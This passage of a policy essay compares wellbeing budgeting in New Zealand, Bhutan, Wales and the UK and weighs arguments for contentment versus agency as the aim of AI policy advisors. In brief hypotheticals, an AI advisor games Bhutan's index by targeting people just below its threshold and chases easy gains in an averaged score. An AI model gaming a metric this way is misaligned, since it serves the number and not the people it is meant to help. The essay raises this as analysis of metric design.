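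Higher incomes and better schools do improve people's lives, and voters had just elected this government. But the duty was meant to make ministers show how concern for wellbeing had shaped their decisions, and they met it by relabelling their existing programme as wellbeing policy. The law allowed this, since economic wellbeing was on its list.

In January 2025 the New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* compared keeping the duty, removing it and tightening it. To tighten it, Parliament could have defined wellbeing, deleted the catch-all about other matters, or required objectives to be stated as outcomes for which people could later hold the government to account. The Treasury rated removal and tightening equally on its main criterion, transparency. Tightening did better on consistency over time but worse on flexibility and durability, so the Treasury rated removal higher overall.

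Flexibility meant a government's freedom to set out its priorities as it saw fit, so any duty strong enough to change a budget would score lower on it. The durability argument was that future governments would be more likely to repeal a stricter rule. That may be true, though the loose rule lasted only six years. In the same document, the New Zealand Treasury took the opposite view of flexibility when it recommended detailed legal rules for disclosing risks to the public finances, because looser rules might let the quality of disclosure slip.

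It had consulted only within government and with two offices of Parliament, and its own review panel found that this fell short of the required standard. The public could comment when a parliamentary committee took submissions, until July 2025. The Council of Trade Unions, in its *Submission on the Public Finance Amendment Bill*, called the repeal "a step backwards" and argued that the provisions reminded governments what fiscal policy is for. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, supported removal, as did James Ross of the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group for lower spending. In Scoop's *Goodbye Budget Vibes, Hello Real-World Value*, Ross said that loneliness, housing quality and happiness all matter but that legislating for "the vibe" was never going to work.

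New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* received assent on 2 April 2026 and came into force on 1 July. It repeals the duty to explain how wellbeing objectives guided the budget and deletes "and wellbeing" from a heading. It also repeals the duty to publish a wellbeing report, the second of which would have been due by November 2026. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), the version that went out for submissions, also removed the duty to announce the objectives.

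Nicola Willis, the finance minister, said that the Treasury should concentrate on economic and fiscal advice, not "hazy feel-good ideas that sound nice" (Inside Government, 2026). She also argued, as Budget 2024 had, that wellbeing comes from a strong economy and better public services. The claim that the objectives were a distraction is weak, because the Treasury expected dropping them to save only a little in compliance costs. The unions' argument is also weak, because ministers received their legal reminder in 2024 and carried on as planned.

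### Did the budgets change anything?

The Treasury's main evidence on spending was an assessment that Derek Gill published in *Public Sector Journal* in 2024. Gill concluded that wellbeing budgeting had made no "appreciable practical difference" to the major decisions, apart from a few small programmes. The Treasury cited this finding as a reason to remove the duty, but it supports tightening the duty equally well.

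It is harder to tell whether people's lives improved. The pandemic reached New Zealand about ten months after the first Wellbeing Budget and affected almost everything the framework covers, and there is no similar country without the policy to compare it with. Duncan links record homelessness to the removal of wellbeing from the budget, but the legal duty was in force until two months before she wrote, so it evidently hadn't prevented the rise.

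Ministers could rename their economic goals as wellbeing objectives, but they had less freedom with child poverty, because a separate 2018 law requires governments to set targets for it and report on them with each budget. By Waatea News' count, the report grew from ten pages in 2019 to thirteen in 2023, then shrank to four in 2024. The government still had to acknowledge in the 2024 report that high inflation and living costs had raised child poverty.

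### Bhutan's thresholds

Bhutan measures Gross National Happiness with a survey covering nine domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, living standards, time use, culture, community, ecology and governance. Despite the name, contentment is a small part of the measure. Life satisfaction is one of 33 indicators, and political participation is another.

Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold, and going beyond it earns nothing extra. Someone who sleeps eight hours has enough sleep, so a ninth hour adds nothing to the index. A person counts as happy if they have enough in indicators that carry about two-thirds of the total weight. The index is then:

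GNH = H + (1 − H) × A

where H is the share of people who count as happy, and A is the average share of the weighted indicators in which everyone else has enough. In 2010, H was 40.9% and A was 56.6%:

0.409 + 0.591 × 0.566 ≈ 0.74

By 2022 the index had risen to 0.78.

A total of WELLBYs can rise because people who already live well become more satisfied. Bhutan's thresholds limit this, since extra income for a rich family adds nothing. But someone with enough in 64% of the indicators contributes 0.64 to the average, while anyone past the two-thirds line contributes a full 1. Moving the first person across that line adds 0.36, while moving someone from 30% to 40% adds only 0.10, though that person is far worse off. An AI instructed to raise the index at the lowest cost would therefore look for people just below the line.

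Bhutan screens draft policies with a different tool. Officials score each policy from 1 (harmful) to 4 (beneficial), with 2 for uncertain and 3 for neutral, on about twenty questions drawn from the nine domains. The policy passes if its average score is at least 3. Because a harmful score is two points below neutral and a beneficial score is one point above, it takes two benefits to offset each harm. This is more cautious than weighting harms and benefits equally, but a policy that seriously damages one domain can still pass. In 2022 the government dissolved the planning commission that ran the screening and moved its functions to other offices.

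### Wales and its roads

Wales extended the duty beyond ministers to public bodies such as councils and health boards. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. Ministers and these bodies must set objectives that contribute to the goals and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. They must also consider how to involve people who have an interest in the goals. A Future Generations Commissioner can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations, but cannot overrule it. The body must follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same result. The courts have done little to enforce the duty. When campaigners used the Act to challenge a school closure, the High Court refused permission for the case because it considered the duty too general for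 individuals to enforce.

The best-known dispute was over the Welsh Government's plan to build a motorway around Newport. At the public inquiry, the government argued that the road was consistent with the Act, but Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, disagreed. The planning inspector supported the road, but in June 2019 the new first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and the harm to the environment. In February 2023 ministers dropped or changed most of the road schemes that an independent panel had reviewed.

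Unlike New Zealand's law, the Act gave opponents of the motorway an official with a statutory role who could publicly contradict the government. It is much less clear that the Act decided the outcome. People used its seven goals to argue both for and against the road, and Drakeford might have rejected it on cost alone.

### Britain's Green Book

The Green Book is the British government's guidance on comparing ways to spend public money. Departments must follow it when they propose significant spending, so it has more practical force than New Zealand's objectives had. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the shorter edition published in February, counts everything that affects people's wellbeing as part of a policy's value, and it keeps the WELLBY as one way to price a benefit. But it leaves the choice of objectives to the government, and an option that doesn't meet the objective cannot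 count as value for money, however satisfied it would make people.

Other rules in the guidance can exclude wellbeing benefits from the calculation. Unemployment has one of the best-established effects on life satisfaction, but analysts should normally assume that anyone who fills a new job has left another one. They therefore can't count lower unemployment as a benefit of a project that creates jobs, unless the department has compelling evidence and its chief economist approves. This is a sensible guard against inflated claims, but an AI advisor following the guidance could count the satisfaction people get from a new park and ignore how a new factory benefits the unemployed.

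The new edition gives less weight to the benefit-cost ratio, which divides a proposal's benefits by its costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains that no single figure is enough to judge value for money, and that analysts should use such figures only to compare options with the same objective. This helps policies whose benefits have no price, such as a right of appeal, because a low ratio no longer rules a policy out.

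It is less welcome to people who want to divide the whole budget according to wellbeing. In the House of Commons on 23 June 2026, the Labour MP Peter Lamb said that expensive projects often do little for wellbeing while much cheaper ones can have a dramatic effect. To act on that, a government would have to compare projects with different objectives, and under the guidance analysts should not use these figures for such comparisons.

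Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records that Lamb asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether the government would update its 2021 guidance on valuing wellbeing. She didn't say. She replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, talked mostly about investment outside London and the south-east, and promised Lamb a meeting with a minister. In another exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *National Wellbeing Indicators*, an MP complained that officials use the Green Book's wellbeing indicators "sporadically at best" and asked for this to be made mandatory. The minister said that was a question for the Treasury.

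The government's later changes concerned other things. In October it promised to strengthen the case for connected housing and transport projects in particular places, according to BusinessGreen's *Green Book* (2026). On 28 October HM Treasury updated the Green Book again to change how it discounts future costs and benefits.

The table compares who controlled the measures in each country and who could enforce them.

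| | Who chose the indicators | Citizens' part | Who could enforce the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2020–2026 | Treasury officials, with advice from experts | Consultation on the framework, little on the report | Nobody; Parliament and the auditors could criticise |
| Bhutan | Mainly researchers at a state-backed institute | They answer the survey; officials screen policies | The government itself |
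| Wales | Ministers, after consultation | A national conversation before the Act, and a duty to involve people | The commissioner and auditors can recommend, but not compel |
| UK Green Book | HM Treasury chose life satisfaction for valuation | Statisticians asked the public what matters for a wider set of measures, but not for the WELLBY | HM Treasury, when it approves spending |

### Giving an AI one of these frameworks

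An official who told an AI advisor to follow New Zealand's national wellbeing framework would have left most of the advisor's aim undecided. To rank two policies that do well in different domains, an advisor has to weight the domains. If officials don't supply the weights, they will come from the model's training or the wording of the request.

The aim could also change without any change in the law, because the 2020 Act allowed ministers to set different objectives. For example, an AI advisor might compare automatic support for disabled adults, with no appeal, with a budget that they control and can dispute. Under the 2024 goals of efficient services and disciplined spending, it would probably favour automatic support. If ministers had made civic engagement and people's control over services an objective, it would probably have favoured the budget.

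A duty to explain is also less useful now that a language model can explain almost anything. Ministers in New Zealand had to describe how wellbeing objectives had guided their decisions, but a chatbot could write a persuasive description even for a budget that had ignored those objectives. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue strongly for either side of a question. A government could instead have the advisor rank the options twice, with and without the wellbeing objectives, and publish both lists. If the two lists were the same year after year, the objectives would be having little influence.

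Under the Green Book, a lot depends on the objective an official writes before the advisor starts work. If the objective is to halve the time disabled people wait for support, the advisor may drop the personal budget, which takes longer to arrange, from the first list of options before anyone has weighed the right to dispute a decision. If the objective is to give disabled people more control over their care, the advisor will drop the automatic version instead.

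## What are the arguments for contentment and for agency?

Britain's guidance leaves the choice of objective to ministers, and New Zealand's law let ministers rename the objective they already had. Neither contains an argument for why an AI advisor should aim at contentment rather than agency, or vice versa. Philosophers and economists have argued for both, but nearly every argument depends on a premise that a sensible person could reject.

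### Counting everyone's happiness equally

Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, made the classic case for happiness in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so a government should judge a law by estimating how strong, lasting and certain the pleasures and pains would be for each person affected, then adding up the results. Everyone counts equally in this sum, whatever their rank. John Stuart Mill later credited Bentham with the maxim that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one, which was a radical rule when only a small minority of British men could vote.

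Bentham had no good way to measure pleasure. The economist Richard Layard argued in *Happiness* (2005) that surveys now provide one. His case runs roughly like this:

1. Income, health and freedom matter because of how they make people feel.
2. Happiness needs no further reason of this kind, because it is good in itself.
3. Each person's happiness matters as much as anyone else's.
4. Surveys measure happiness well enough to compare policies.
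5. Governments should therefore choose the policies that produce the most happiness.

Layard also makes a practical argument, quoted in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008), that appeals to freedom or loving-kindness "will help little" when a government has to decide how to treat criminals or solve traffic problems. He is right that the principle that people should be free doesn't much help a minister choose between a bypass and a tram. But this only shows that governments need some way of making trade-offs, and that could include other things besides happiness.

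The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reject Layard's conclusion but acknowledge the democratic appeal of happiness data. Surveys give each person equal weight, while market prices mostly reflect the preferences of people with money. Suppose a quieter road would raise satisfaction by 0.1 points in both a rich household and a poor one. The rich household would pay £1,000 a year for it, while the poor one, with less to spare, would pay only £100. An analysis based on what people would pay gives the rich household ten times the weight, whereas one based on satisfaction treats the two alike.

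A random survey also reaches people who would never write to a minister or hire a lobbyist, but they can say very little in it. If a tenant rates her life 4 out of 10, her answer doesn't show that the problem is damp in her home, or that she wants the council to prosecute her landlord.

Equal weight in a sum can also lead to very unequal treatment. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised this objection in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), with the case of a disabled person who gets half as much happiness from any given income as someone else does. Suppose that happiness rises with the logarithm of income and a government has £60,000 to divide between the two. To produce the most happiness, it chooses a for the disabled person and b for the other so as to maximise

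½ ln(a) + ln(b), where a + b = £60,000

The solution is a = £20,000 and b = £40,000. The disabled person was already worse off and now gets half as much money as the other person, because money adds less to their happiness. Layard favours giving extra weight to the least happy, which would narrow the gap or reverse it. But the size of that weight depends on a view about fairness and can't be determined from happiness surveys.

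### Subsidies in return for happiness

Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) apply the case for happiness to the AI industry in *Rethinking EU AI policy*. They point out that the public supports AI companies with tax breaks, direct funding, privileged access to land, water, electricity and data, and weaker regulation. This makes the public a shareholder "in all but name", but they argue that it gets little in return. Economic growth is an unreliable return because its benefits may go to a few people while everyone bears the costs. They therefore want governments to require companies that seek subsidies to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and to hold them to those predictions. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Sandra Wachter adds that the case for deregulation leaves out effects such as the number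 of people who will lose access to legal recourse when AI harms them.

The paper behind the proposal, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* (2026), draws on psychology to identify three main sources of happiness: relatedness (lasting bonds with other people and with nature), competence (acting effectively) and autonomy (acting in ways that one endorses from within). Wachter and colleagues count flattering chatbots that keep people online as a threat to autonomy, so under their version of happiness a company would not earn rewards simply by pleasing its users.

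Their concept of autonomy is narrower than agency, though. It is partly a feeling that "this is really coming from me". A disabled woman could have that feeling about a care plan that a chatbot had talked her into, even if she had no alternative and no way to appeal. Autonomy also counts in their scheme because it makes people happy, so a product that reduced people's autonomy but made them happier overall would pass a test based on happiness.

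The predictions would be difficult to check. At the British value of £13,000 per WELLBY, a subsidy of £1.3 billion has to produce 100,000 WELLBYs to justify its cost. That is about 0.002 points for a year for each of roughly 54 million adults. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average in a survey of 300,000 people will typically change by about 0.005 points from one year to the next by chance, which would hide the effect. The evidence would have to come from trials among a product's users, and a company with a subsidy at stake shouldn't run them.

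### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick questioned whether only feelings matter. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Inside, they would believe it was all really happening. Every two years they could come out for a few hours to choose their next experiences.

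Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. He thought they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in the machine's tank is neither brave nor kind. If only experience mattered, people would have every reason to plug in, so their refusal would mean that something else matters too.

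People might refuse to enter the machine for other reasons, such as fear that it will break down or attachment to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine. When he gave them no details of their real lives, close to half chose to stay in. So people probably refuse partly because they prefer what is familiar. But about half still wanted to leave a life that felt fine, which is hard to explain if they care only about feelings.

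Even if Nozick is right, his argument doesn't establish that advisors should aim at agency, because a person could care about having real friends and real achievements without wanting to contest government decisions. It does show a weakness in satisfaction scores, since people can only rate the life they think they have. For example, if a benefits office hides its mistakes well enough, its claimants will be as satisfied as if it had made none.

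### Adaptive preferences

People can also understand their circumstances fully and still have stopped wanting anything better. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called preferences that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances adaptive preferences. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less is different because he has chosen his preferences. Elster asked why a society should be guided by what people want if a lack of options has shaped their wants.

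In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so Sen thought it much more likely that they had learned to expect little than that they were healthier. A government that assigned doctors by reported health would have sent almost all of them to the men.

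In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes how such preferences can change. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began asking local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Because their discontent had risen sharply, an advisor that judged the programme by their satisfaction at that point would have recommended closing it.

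Elster, Sen and Nussbaum all conclude that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people live, because people can be satisfied with conditions that are bad for them. Nussbaum also argues that governments should secure every citizen a minimum level of each capability on her list, even for people who say they are satisfied with less.

The more completely people adapt to deprivation, the less reliable happiness surveys are. But people don't get used to everything, and average life satisfaction is much lower in poor countries than in rich ones, so the scores still reflect deprivation. They probably reflect it least among people who have been deprived all their lives.

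The harder problem is deciding whose preferences are adaptive. When disabled people report good lives, others often conclude that they have merely lowered their standards. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this conclusion assumes without proof that disability makes a life worse. A government could make the same mistake when choosing how to support disabled adults. Some people who say they are happy with automatic help may have given up hope of anything better, and others may prefer to spend their time on something other than managing a budget, but an advisor can't tell from their scores which are which.

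Adaptive preferences are a reason to give people more options and ask them again, rather than to overrule them. The women in Andhra Pradesh decided for themselves that they wanted clean water, once they began to think they might get it. Adaptive preferences therefore support agency more clearly than they support any expert's list of what people need.

### Sen on wellbeing and agency

In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen argued that a person's wellbeing and agency cannot be reduced to each other. People have aims beyond their own lives. A woman who gives up a well-paid job to campaign for accessible buses may end up poorer, more tired and less satisfied, and still be doing what she thinks most worthwhile. Sen also distinguished what people achieve from what they are free to achieve, so a government can ask about four things: her wellbeing, her freedom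 to achieve wellbeing, her success in pursuing her aims, and her freedom to pursue them.

| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | She is healthy, comfortable and has good company | She could have these things if she chose to |
| Agency | The city buys accessible buses | She could campaign for them, or for something else, with some chance of success |

A life satisfaction score measures, at best, only what is in the top left cell of the table. Sen argues that people have aims beyond their own wellbeing and that respecting them means giving those aims some weight, so a government that considers only wellbeing leaves out something important.

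A defender of desire theories would reply that getting what she wants is part of the campaigner's wellbeing, so there is no conflict. But this reply makes it very hard to describe anyone as sacrificing their own wellbeing for a cause. A more serious difficulty is that some people's aims are cruel or trivial. Sen limits the claim to aims that people have reason to value, which requires somebody to judge those reasons.

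Sen's work could also support an argument for automation. He distinguishes control from effective power, which people have when things turn out as they would have chosen, even if someone else makes the decisions. By this standard, software that correctly predicted what help each disabled adult would choose, and sent it, would add to their freedom even if nobody asked them.

### Freedom as the power to contest

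The philosopher Philip Pettit would call those adults unfree, however well the software worked. In *Republicanism* (1997) he gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only for as long as the master allows it. Pettit concludes that freedom means not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power, and he applies the idea to governments here and in *On the People's Terms* (2012):

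1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices and they have no control over that interference.
2. Governments interfere in everyone's choices through laws, taxes and decisions about services.
3. Citizens are therefore free only if they share control of their government.
4. Elections give them some control over its general direction, but little over a decision that harms one person or a small minority.
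5. They therefore also need effective ways to contest particular decisions.

Pettit compares citizens to authors when they vote and to editors when they object to what the government does. For citizens to contest decisions effectively, officials must give reasons that people can challenge, people from every part of society must have a way to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. Nobody is entitled to win, and someone who loses an appeal about her care budget is still free if she can regard the result as tough luck rather than a sign that the system is biased against people like her.

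One difficulty is deciding when unused power makes people unfree. Any large enough group of citizens could gang up on a neighbour, so if the possibility of interference is enough, nobody has ever been free. If only likely interference counts, a master who is certain never to interfere doesn't reduce anyone's freedom. Pettit answers that laws and institutions can reduce domination by penalising interference and opening it to challenge, even if they can't abolish domination. That seems reasonable, but it makes freedom a matter of degree, and a government may have to decide how much accuracy to give up for more freedom.

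Suppose an automatic system with no appeal makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions about support. A slower system makes 1,000 mistakes in the same number of decisions, and appeals correct 300 of them. Pettit's argument favours the slower system, though it leaves 700 people with the wrong support instead of 100. Most people in need of care would hesitate to accept that. In practice, a government can usually add appeals to the more accurate system, so it rarely has to choose between the two. Pettit's argument gives it a good reason to pay for appeals even if they would never change satisfaction scores.

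### When happiness becomes a target

Frey and Stutzer doubt that a government would maximise happiness even if that were the right aim. They describe what politicians want as

G = G(H, P, I)

where H is the population's happiness, P is the private benefit that politicians get from power, and I is their party's ideological goals. Politicians also need enough votes to stay in office. When they expect to win comfortably, they can pursue P and I. When they might lose, they pursue votes, and what wins votes is often different from what makes people happy, because voters may not connect a policy with its effects. An advisor that recommends the happiest option is therefore advising people who have other reasons to choose something else.

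Once a government makes happiness its official goal, it has a reason to make the figures look good. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, give the example of unemployment in Britain in the 1980s. The government tied the official count to the number of people claiming benefits, so the figure fell every time it restricted who could claim. All but one of the changes to the count lowered it. Statisticians who compile a happiness index face many similar choices, such as whether to include prisoners and how to treat people who don't respond. If no method produces a figure the government likes, it can commission another index.

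Citizens can distort the figures too. If poorer regions get more money when their residents are unhappy, those residents have a reason to report less happiness than they feel. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once a national happiness index becomes a policy goal, it "can no longer be trusted to reflect people's true happiness".

That conclusion is too sweeping. One person among hundreds of thousands can't noticeably change a national average, and few people will lie to an interviewer for no benefit. The danger is much greater when money depends on an individual's answer. Frey and Stutzer imagine courts that pay less compensation to accident victims who adapt quickly, which would give every victim a reason to claim to be adapting slowly. The government's incentive to manipulate is harder to dismiss, but it applies to any target, including an index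 of agency. Frey and Stutzer suggest that an independent body, like an independent central bank, could collect the data, though they add that nobody has yet tested how well this would work.

Their other objection would hold even if the data were perfect. A government that maximises happiness treats citizens as "metric stations", which send in readings for someone else to act on. In a democracy, people also argue, organise and change their minds. Frey and Stutzer add that some decisions have to come before maximising. For example, people with expensive tastes suffer more from income tax, but whether they should pay less is a question of fairness that has to be decided collectively, because the data can't settle it. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and public policy*, concludes that happiness research should inform democratic debate about a society's problems and institutions, not replace it with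 a rule for maximising.

Layard could reply that he is proposing a goal for elected governments, and that citizens who answer a survey still have their vote. This is partly right, because a minister who sees the happiness figures still has to defend a decision in parliament. But the objection applies much more strongly to an AI advisor that ranks every option by a happiness score, particularly if ministers get used to accepting the top one.

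### Whose standard of wellbeing

Layard was also one of a group of economists, led by Paul Frijters, who argued in 2020 that wellbeing should be the goal of government. In *Happiness economics as technocracy*, Singh and Alexandrova (2020) reject three assumptions they identify in that argument: that policy should rest on facts about the net effect of each factor on happiness, that experts at the centre should run wellbeing policy, and that the only credible critics are people who don't value happiness.

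An average can hide opposite effects on different people. If a reform to home care raises satisfaction by 1 point for half the people who use it and lowers it by 0.8 points for the other half, the average rises by 0.1. An advisor looking for the highest average would recommend the reform for everyone. Someone who spoke to the users might discover that it suited people with family nearby but left the others without the help they needed, and could then offer both the old and new versions. Singh and Alexandrova want wellbeing policy to be pluralistic, sensitive to context and participatory. In CRASSH's *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well-being and alternatives to technocracy*, Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, explains that researchers have to simplify and narrow wellbeing and represent it with an indicator before they can study it scientifically, which makes the concept more useful but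 removes some of its meaning.

A finance ministry can't consult every group before it compares a thousand proposals, and outsiders can check a published formula more easily than a series of meetings. These points concern how to apply a standard of wellbeing, but they don't show that experts should choose it.

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius offer a way to keep wellbeing as the aim without letting officials define it. They argue that philosophers still disagree about what wellbeing is, and that a government should not impose one answer on people who reject it. Policymakers should therefore promote wellbeing by each person's own standards, whichever theory turns out to be true. These standards are what people value in their lives on reflection, not every passing preference. If a monk values devotion above feeling cheerful, a policy that makes him more cheerful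 but less devout has not helped him.

This answers the charge of imposing an ideal, and it partly supports life satisfaction surveys, since people can judge their lives by whatever standard they like. But a score doesn't show which standard a person used. The monk and a champion cyclist may both answer 8 for entirely different reasons, and an advisor given only their scores can't tell which policies would help either of them. Values, like preferences, can also adapt to poor circumstances. And when a policy affects millions of people with different standards, somebody has to decide how to combine those standards. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022), in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, therefore look for an alternative to the social planner, the imagined official who weighs up everyone's wellbeing from above.

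Bennett School (2021) describes a principle from the literature on nudging, that governments which steer citizens towards better choices must let the citizens decide what "better" means. It notes that many wellbeing policies don't fit this principle well, because they aim to change people's mental states directly. If a programme changes what people value, "their own standards" could mean the ones they had before it or the ones they have now.

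### What an agency goal can get wrong

An advisor that aims at agency can end up serving people who are already good at getting what they want. The political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady showed in *Voice and Equality* (1995) that Americans with more money, education and practice at organising take more part in politics. Appeals against official decisions are likely to follow the same pattern. Suppose a council makes mistakes in the cases of 100 out of 1,000 graduates and 100 out of 1,000 people who left school early. If 40 of the wronged graduates appeal but only 10 of the wronged early leavers do, and every appeal succeeds, 60 mistakes remain among the graduates and 90 among the early leavers.

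Appeals leave both groups better off, so the unequal result is not a reason to abolish them unless the budget is fixed. In that case, the money for each successful appeal comes from people who didn't appeal. A government can reduce the gap by paying for advocates or by checking a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Surveys can also help. If residents of a district report very low satisfaction with home care but file no appeals, they most likely don't know how to appeal or don't think it is worth trying.

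Choice can also be a burden. In the English trial of individual budgets, older people who had a budget reported worse psychological wellbeing than those who received ordinary services. Glendinning and colleagues suggested that planning and managing their own support might have felt like extra work. Someone who is ill and frightened may reasonably want a competent person to arrange everything. This is a serious objection to requiring people to choose, but a much weaker one to allowing it. A good default spares people the work, and the right to change it and to appeal leaves them in control.

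The most worrying objection is that governments can use talk of agency to excuse neglect. A government could cut each disabled adult's weekly support from £400 to £280, hand it over as a personal budget and describe the change as empowerment. If the money then ran out, the person who spent it would appear to be at fault. An advisor that judged agency by people's rights on paper would approve of the change, while one that judged it by their real options would object, because a budget too small to hire a carer provides very few. But the second advisor would still have to weigh the loss of money against the gain in control, and the idea of agency provides no rule for trading one against the other.

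### Putting agency inside wellbeing

Several organisations avoid the choice by treating agency as part of wellbeing. Carnegie UK, an independent foundation that tries to influence public policy, divides what it calls collective wellbeing into social, economic, environmental and democratic parts. Democratic wellbeing means that "we all have a voice in decisions that affect us". Carnegie UK wants governments to give all four parts equal consideration.

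Carnegie UK's *Democratic wellbeing varies across English regions* (2026) reports a survey of 4,452 adults in England. Out of 100, social wellbeing scored 71, economic 70, environmental 62 and democratic 41. Only 14% of people felt they could influence decisions affecting their local area, and 7% felt they could influence decisions affecting the UK. Disabled people scored 54 for collective wellbeing overall, nine points below everyone else. Life satisfaction figures alone would not show a government whether people thought they had a say.

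England's overall score was 61, the plain average of the four parts, so a gain in one part can offset a loss in another. If democratic wellbeing fell from 41 to 31 while economic wellbeing rose from 70 to 80, the overall score would still be 61. An advisor told to raise that score would pursue the easiest gains, and it might well be easier to pay people a little more than to give them more say.

The democratic score also depends on what people feel and how much they trust institutions. A government could raise both with a good advertising campaign, while people who have just learned how to challenge a bad decision may trust their council less. A measure of how much influence people think they have is therefore closer to contentment than its name suggests. An auditor would also want to know how many decisions people contested and how many they changed.

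Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, deals with the problem of averages by adding thresholds. Ruan defines value as a contribution to people's lasting capabilities to flourish and requires it to preserve their agency. Below a critical level, a loss in one area can't be made up by gains in another. If the threshold for democratic wellbeing were 40, for example, no rise in incomes could justify letting it fall to 31. Ruan's particular reason for protecting agency from AI is that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to create. But the theory is in words rather than equations, and it leaves the level of each threshold to a "legitimate decision procedure", which people would still have to agree on.

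Carnegie UK has extended its approach to cover AI. It wants collective wellbeing to be the main framework for governing AI across the UK, with particular attention to how the public sector uses it, according to *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026), TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's summary of the foundation's report of the same name. Under such a framework, an official who asked an AI advisor to compare ways of supporting disabled adults would have to include those adults' say over the decision, even if no trial had measured it. The official would still have to tell the advisor how much extra comfort would justify taking that say away, or that no amount would.

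## Do people become happier when they have more say?

If having more control reliably made people more satisfied, officials wouldn't have to decide how much comfort to give up for it. An advisor told to raise satisfaction scores would protect votes and appeals anyway, because removing them would lower the scores. Switzerland is a good place to test whether it does, because citizens have more power over their government in some cantons, or states, than in others.

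### Referendums in Swiss cantons

Swiss citizens can collect signatures to propose a law or to force a vote on one, but some cantons make this much easier than others. Frey and Stutzer (1999), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, gave each of the 26 cantons a score from 1 (hard) to 6 (easy). The score covers four instruments: initiatives to change the canton's constitution, initiatives to change its laws, referendums on laws and referendums on new spending. For each, they rated obstacles such as the number of signatures required and the time allowed to collect them, then averaged the ratings. Geneva had the lowest score, 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft the highest, 5.69.

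They then compared these scores with a 1992 survey in which 6,134 residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. After allowing for age, income, employment and other differences, each extra point on the index went with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who were "completely satisfied". That amounts to a difference of 11 percentage points between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft. Unemployment lowered the same share by 21 points, but only among the unemployed, whereas a canton's constitution applies to everyone who lives there.

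Average satisfaction rose by about 0.12 points for each point on the index. In a canton with a million adults, a one-point increase in the index would be worth about £1.5 billion a year at the British value of £13,000 per WELLBY, if the Swiss and British scales are similar enough. An advisor that relied on this result and aimed only at satisfaction would recommend easier referendums to almost any government.

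Voters might be happier because referendums bring policies closer to what they want, or because they like taking part. To separate these explanations, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreign residents, who live under the same policies but generally can't vote. For each additional point on the index, the share of people who were completely satisfied was 3.4 percentage points higher among the Swiss but only 1.0 point higher among foreigners, and the result for foreigners could easily have been due to chance. Frey and Stutzer concluded that about two-thirds of the benefit came from the democratic process itself. But the sample had only 743 foreigners, and when they tested the difference between the two groups directly, it was not significant even at the 10% level.

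Language is a bigger problem, because the five cantons with the lowest scores (Geneva, Ticino, Neuchâtel, Vaud and Fribourg) are mostly French- or Italian-speaking, and most German-speaking cantons score much higher. Frey and Stutzer checked whether language explained their result, and the effect of political rights barely changed. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data and controlled more carefully for language and religion. It found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language, and no effect within language groups. Comparing German speakers only with each other leaves fewer cantons, so a small effect could go undetected, but Frey and Stutzer's original estimate was not that small.

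*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) partly avoids the language problem by also measuring how many votes a canton holds each year. The share of German speakers in a canton is closely correlated with its index of rights (0.82) but not with its number of votes (0.19). If people enjoy taking part, they should be happier where votes are frequent. The paper analyzes a 2006 survey of 5,565 people using six models of rights and six of the frequency of votes, with controls for language, religion and cantonal finances. None showed a substantial positive effect on life satisfaction.

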